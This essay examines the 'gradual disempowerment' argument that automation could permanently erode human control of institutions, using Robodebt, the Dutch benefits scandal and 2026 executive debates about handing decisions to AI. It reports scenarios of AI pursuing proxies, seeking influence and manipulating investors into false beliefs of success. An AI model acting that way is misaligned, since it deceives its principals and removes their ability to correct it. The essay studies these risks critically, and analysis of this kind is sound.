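The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an international report on AI safety, observes that people cannot approve every action as AI agents carry out longer tasks. It cites the AI developers Anthropic and Perplexity on approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they stop reading them. It also cites Google DeepMind on the possibility that attackers could cause this fatigue deliberately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026)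 includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents interact.

The usual remedy is to ask less often, and about more important things. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that reserve approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions and relax it as an agent proves reliable. Evidence from medicine supports such sorting. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals with the same warnings about drug interactions. One graded them by severity and the other showed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. (They accepted all of the most severe ones at the first, but there the software did not let them proceed otherwise.)

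However, sorting requests by importance also filters what the programmer sees, so a dangerous command that looks routine can go through without review. As with a moderation queue, the programmer can check for this by spending part of the hour, perhaps ten minutes, on a random sample of the actions that the software did not escalate.

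## The argument from small losses to a permanent loss of control

A bank that samples its filter's rejections can find out how much control it has lost and regain some of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many such losses across companies, governments and culture could add up to a loss of control that nobody can reverse. People would then be unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019).

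In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the argument has five premises:

1. Automated steps gain real authority over a growing share of important decisions.
2. Each step benefits whoever takes it, or competition forces it on them.
3. Nobody sees or answers for the total, and reversing it gets more expensive over time.
4. The automated systems pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for a goal, that differ from what people would choose on reflection.
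5. Losses of control in different institutions reinforce one another until people cannot undo them.

If all five premises hold, people could permanently lose control of their institutions while keeping the right to vote, own shares and sign decisions. The premises about competition and reinforcement come mainly from Kulveit and colleagues, and the one about proxies comes mainly from Christiano. Both sources describe how hard it would be to notice the change and reverse it.

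Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote, shop and complain. But they think it matters more that institutions have never been able to run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. A clerk can also decline to apply a cruel rule. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have fewer reasons to look after its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens.

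For this to happen, it is enough that people and institutions follow their own incentives. It doesn't require an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Christiano's essay also makes a separate argument about AI systems that do seek influence and eventually cause a sudden collapse. He presents both stories as what might happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that humans could lose control even if developers succeed at this.

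Neither work reports an experiment. A version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for a view. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not support the whole path. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Someone who finds every premise fairly plausible can therefore still doubt the conclusion, although people could also lose control by some other route.

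### How quickly automated steps spread

Software has gained real authority in some cases of hiring, lending, moderation and targeting, but nobody seems to have measured its share of important decisions across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the share to grow slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish the invention of a capability from its spread through the economy, which depends on how fast organisations can change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous.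 They also think that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI by specifying its tasks, limiting what it can do and monitoring the results. People could then stay in charge without approving every decision.

Programming has changed faster than this. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than two years. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote over 90% of its own code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But programmers adopt new software unusually quickly, and Anthropic sells Claude, so neither figure is strong evidence about courts or hospitals.

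A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that people can gradually lose control without advanced AI. The second bank's income filter could have run on a computer from the 1990s, and credit scores are older still. Slow adoption of the newest models doesn't stop older tools like these from reducing human control, though it gives people more time to notice the loss if somebody is tracking it. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions that control will disappear within a few years, but a weaker reason to think that people will keep the control they have now.

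### Pressure to automate

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight may become uncompetitive, and that countries that do so may fall behind their rivals. Employers also have to pay a minimum wage and social contributions for people but not for software. Governments have another reason to automate, because an AI system they successfully control will not take bribes or build its own power base, as an official might.

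Competition can lead companies to drop a check even when its total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose human review of a loan application costs a bank 30 euros and catches errors that would on average have cost the applicant 40 euros and the bank 5. A bank that keeps the review after its rivals have dropped it loses 25 euros per application by doing so. Each bank therefore has a reason to drop the review, even though keeping it would leave banks and applicants together 15 euros better off per application.

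Competition sometimes discourages companies from giving up human control. In 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Legislators can also impose the same limit on every competitor, so that none loses business to a rival by obeying it. The United States did this when it capped the number of cervical smears a screener may examine in a day.

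These examples show that competitors do not have to abandon human review, but each depends on conditions that are often missing. The Cruise accident happened in public, whereas a bank's customers rarely learn that it wrongly refused someone else. A national law does not bind another country's army. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more people give up by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. That seems right, and it makes the premise strongest for armed forces and for companies that sell across borders.

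A benefits agency, by contrast, has no rival that could take its claimants. It may automate because the finance ministry wants savings.

### Two systems that governments withdrew

Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the changes were good. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

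But people have noticed harmful automated systems and forced governments to withdraw them. Two well-known cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch tax authority's system for checking childcare benefit claims.

Robodebt looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Robodebt would average this income to 1,000 dollars for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person then seems to have earned money while claiming benefits, and owes a debt unless they can disprove it with old payslips. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. Under Robodebt, the government started about that many cases a week.

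The Dutch software gave each application a risk score that helped determine which families officials would investigate. One of its risk factors was not having Dutch nationality. Officials then often demanded that families repay a whole year's benefits because of a small mistake or a missing document.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Early internal warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | March 2017, from a lawyer at the tax authority |
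| Early public warning | Around the end of 2016, from claimants and the press | August 2017, from the National Ombudsman |
| Withdrawal | November 2019 | By the end of 2020 |
| Time from internal warning | About five years | About three years |
| What forced it | Legal challenges | Parents, journalists and members of parliament |

Before the scheme started, the Australian government's lawyers warned that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. It stopped only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student. It eventually refunded or cancelled more than 1.7 billion dollars in debts claimed from over 400,000 people.

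In the Netherlands, the early warnings were more about the treatment of families than about the software. Switching off the risk model in 2017 would have spared some families an investigation, but officials would still have demanded full repayment from others. The country's highest administrative court accepted these demands until October 2019. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

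Neither case is a clear example of drift. Australian ministers approved Robodebt openly as a way to save money, and Dutch officials made many of the harsh decisions themselves. But in both cases people undid the automated system, which counts against any claim that automation is irreversible as a rule.

However, it took them years, and they had advantages that others would lack. A family that receives a demand for 20,000 euros knows there is a problem and can take the letter to a lawyer, while a job applicant rejected by a filter may never learn that software was involved. Famous cases are also a misleading sample, because they leave out the systems that nobody managed to challenge.

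Trained staff made withdrawal much easier. Once Australia stopped relying on averages, the benefits agency could go back to asking for payslips and bank statements, because it still employed people who knew how to assess them. The Dutch government had a harder time because it had to reconstruct the cases of tens of thousands of parents, many with incomplete files, and it was still paying compensation years later.

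A hypothetical agency needs 1,250 people to assess claims by hand. If 50 experienced assessors remain, and each can train five newcomers a year who can then train others at the same rate, the agency will have 300 assessors after one year and 1,800 after two. If none remain, the agency has to relearn the job from old manuals. A court could still order it to stop using its software, but the agency would then have to stop paying benefits or ask for permission to carry on. A judge might well allow a faulty system rather than let payments stop.

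Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to lose such people before the software can fully replace them. Employers and students have little reason to invest in a skill they expect a machine to take over, so training may decline before the machine is ready. This makes the claim about rising costs more convincing than the claim that nobody will notice. In Australia, thousands of people noticed within months, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

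### Would aligned systems serve people better than officials do?

Christiano worries about proxies because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a company can measure profit more easily than whether it has improved its customers' lives. AI lets people try far more ways of improving these measures, and some will improve the measure without achieving the goal, for example by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. For a while people can spot this and choose a better measure. Christiano expects that job to eventually become too complex for unaided human reasoning, so that people hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable.

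Robodebt is an early, simple example. The government could count the debts it recovered, and the total looked like success as long as it included debts that people did not owe.

Officials also pursue proxies, and they can be tired, prejudiced or corrupt. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they overruled. An AI system that really tried to do what people wanted, and knew more than any official, might serve them better than a government department does today. Christiano partly agrees. He expects legitimate arguments about whether the purposes of AI systems would be worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

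Kulveit and colleagues reply that an AI system can follow its instructions perfectly while the institution around it moves away from what people want. A well-aligned system will pursue the goals of the lender or ministry it serves. If it does so more effectively than people did, a gap between those goals and the public interest will produce worse results than before. This argument is convincing for systems that serve one organisation, but less so for systems that serve individual people. A borrower's AI system could read the bank's rules, discover that the bank ignores cash deposits, and draft a complaint. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. If such delegates worked well and everybody had one, the premise about proxies would be much weaker.

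The objection also does not refute the rest of the argument. If a benevolent system governed people well, they would still have lost control, though they would have less reason to mind. Whether that would be acceptable depends on how much people value deciding for themselves, and on whether they could do anything if they had misjudged the system.

### Do institutions check one another?

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that governments will restrain companies and the public will restrain governments. They answer that the influence institutions have on each other can work for or against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape the law and public opinion.

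Fixing one weakness can also create another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People then have an income, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compared such solutions to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem keeps moving to wherever nobody is looking.

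But mutual reinforcement alone does not make a loss permanent. Suppose people lose *k* units of control in government for every unit they lose in companies, and another *k* units in companies for every unit they lose in government. An initial loss of one unit in companies then grows to 1 + *k*² + *k*⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*²) if *k* is below 1.

| Strength of the link (*k*) | Eventual loss in companies from an initial loss of 1 |
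|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 1 or more | Grows until nothing is left |

If governments instead respond to a loss of control in companies by regulating them more strictly, the same strength of 0.5 shrinks a loss of one unit to 0.8. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that reinforcement happens, but they do not estimate how strong it is, and the conclusion depends on that. The withdrawal of Robodebt is a small piece of evidence for restraint, because a court, lawyers and the press corrected a government department. They could do so partly because they did not rely on the department's software. If the court had used the same system to calculate the debt, it would have been a poor check on the department.

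Another common reply is that AI systems have owners, so power would pass from some people to others and humanity as a whole would keep it. This may well happen, but everyone else would still lose power. The owners might not keep control either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano imagines investors in increasingly profitable companies who try to use their money to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

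The argument's starting point is also open to question. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they add that this does not make them just. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens had little independent influence after accounting for rich people and organised interests. Other researchers have disputed how much this matters, because middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same policies. If Gilens and Page are right, people have less control to lose than the argument suggests, but they are also less able to stop further losses.

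Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over decisions, even on a large scale, does not establish it, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way left to restore control. No existing case comes close to this, so the last step of the argument rests on reasoning about future AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome, but they believe people can still intervene.

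### Open proposals to hand over decisions

When control erodes step by step, nobody proposes giving up all of it. In November 2026, however, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should one day hand decisions to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any human.

The argument followed *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report by Mills (2026) for the news site Axios. According to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems instead of fighting to keep it. They reason much as people do about self-driving cars. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical.

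Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei favoured letting AI decide where lives or safety are at stake, but added that society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they will make worse decisions.

Amodei denied believing that people should surrender their free will to AI, called that account of his views "absurd", and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. His reply depends on a distinction, described in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases. He would also slow or stop some uses, and wants people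 to supervise AI that helps to build its successors. The Straits Times notes that the reply did not address the earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies spoke in favor of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. Castro suggests the executives may disagree less in practice than their language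 implies. None of those named here publicly argued that AI should govern society.

The people who expect humans to lose control to AI may not want that to happen. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay that began as a lecture at Harvard, considers how people can keep control of their institutions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote it in a personal capacity. In the lecture, Ball said that much of the AI industry accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments, and urged the audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar view from an unnamed employee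 of a large AI company, who did not prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

An open handover would count as delegation only if someone entitled to make it knew its full extent and could have refused. An AI company's staff have no right to make that choice for everyone else. The public has had little say over AI so far, according to the 2026 report of Stanford University's AI100 study, as summarised in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). People who accept a handover because they believe it is inevitable do not think they can refuse.

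The comparison with self-driving cars also leaves out whether a mistake could be reversed. A city that regrets its driverless cars can bring back human drivers, as long as enough people still know how to drive, but a society that had handed over its courts, army and government might have nobody left who could take them back. Suppose a handover would bring a benefit of 10 if the AI systems were well aligned and a loss of 100 if they were not. It would be worth making only if the chance of good alignment were above about 91%. If people could take back control after losing only 5, a chance above about 33% would be enough.

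Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single car or drug. It is harder to apply to a government, because much of governing consists of tasks. Officials assess claims, draft rules, decide which complaints to investigate first and choose which papers a minister will read. A department could have a good reason to fully automate each of these tasks. If it automated all of them, software would be doing most of the governing, even if everyone involved sincerely opposed handing over control. To keep to Amodei's distinction, a parliament would have to consider the tasks together and decide how many it was willing to give up.
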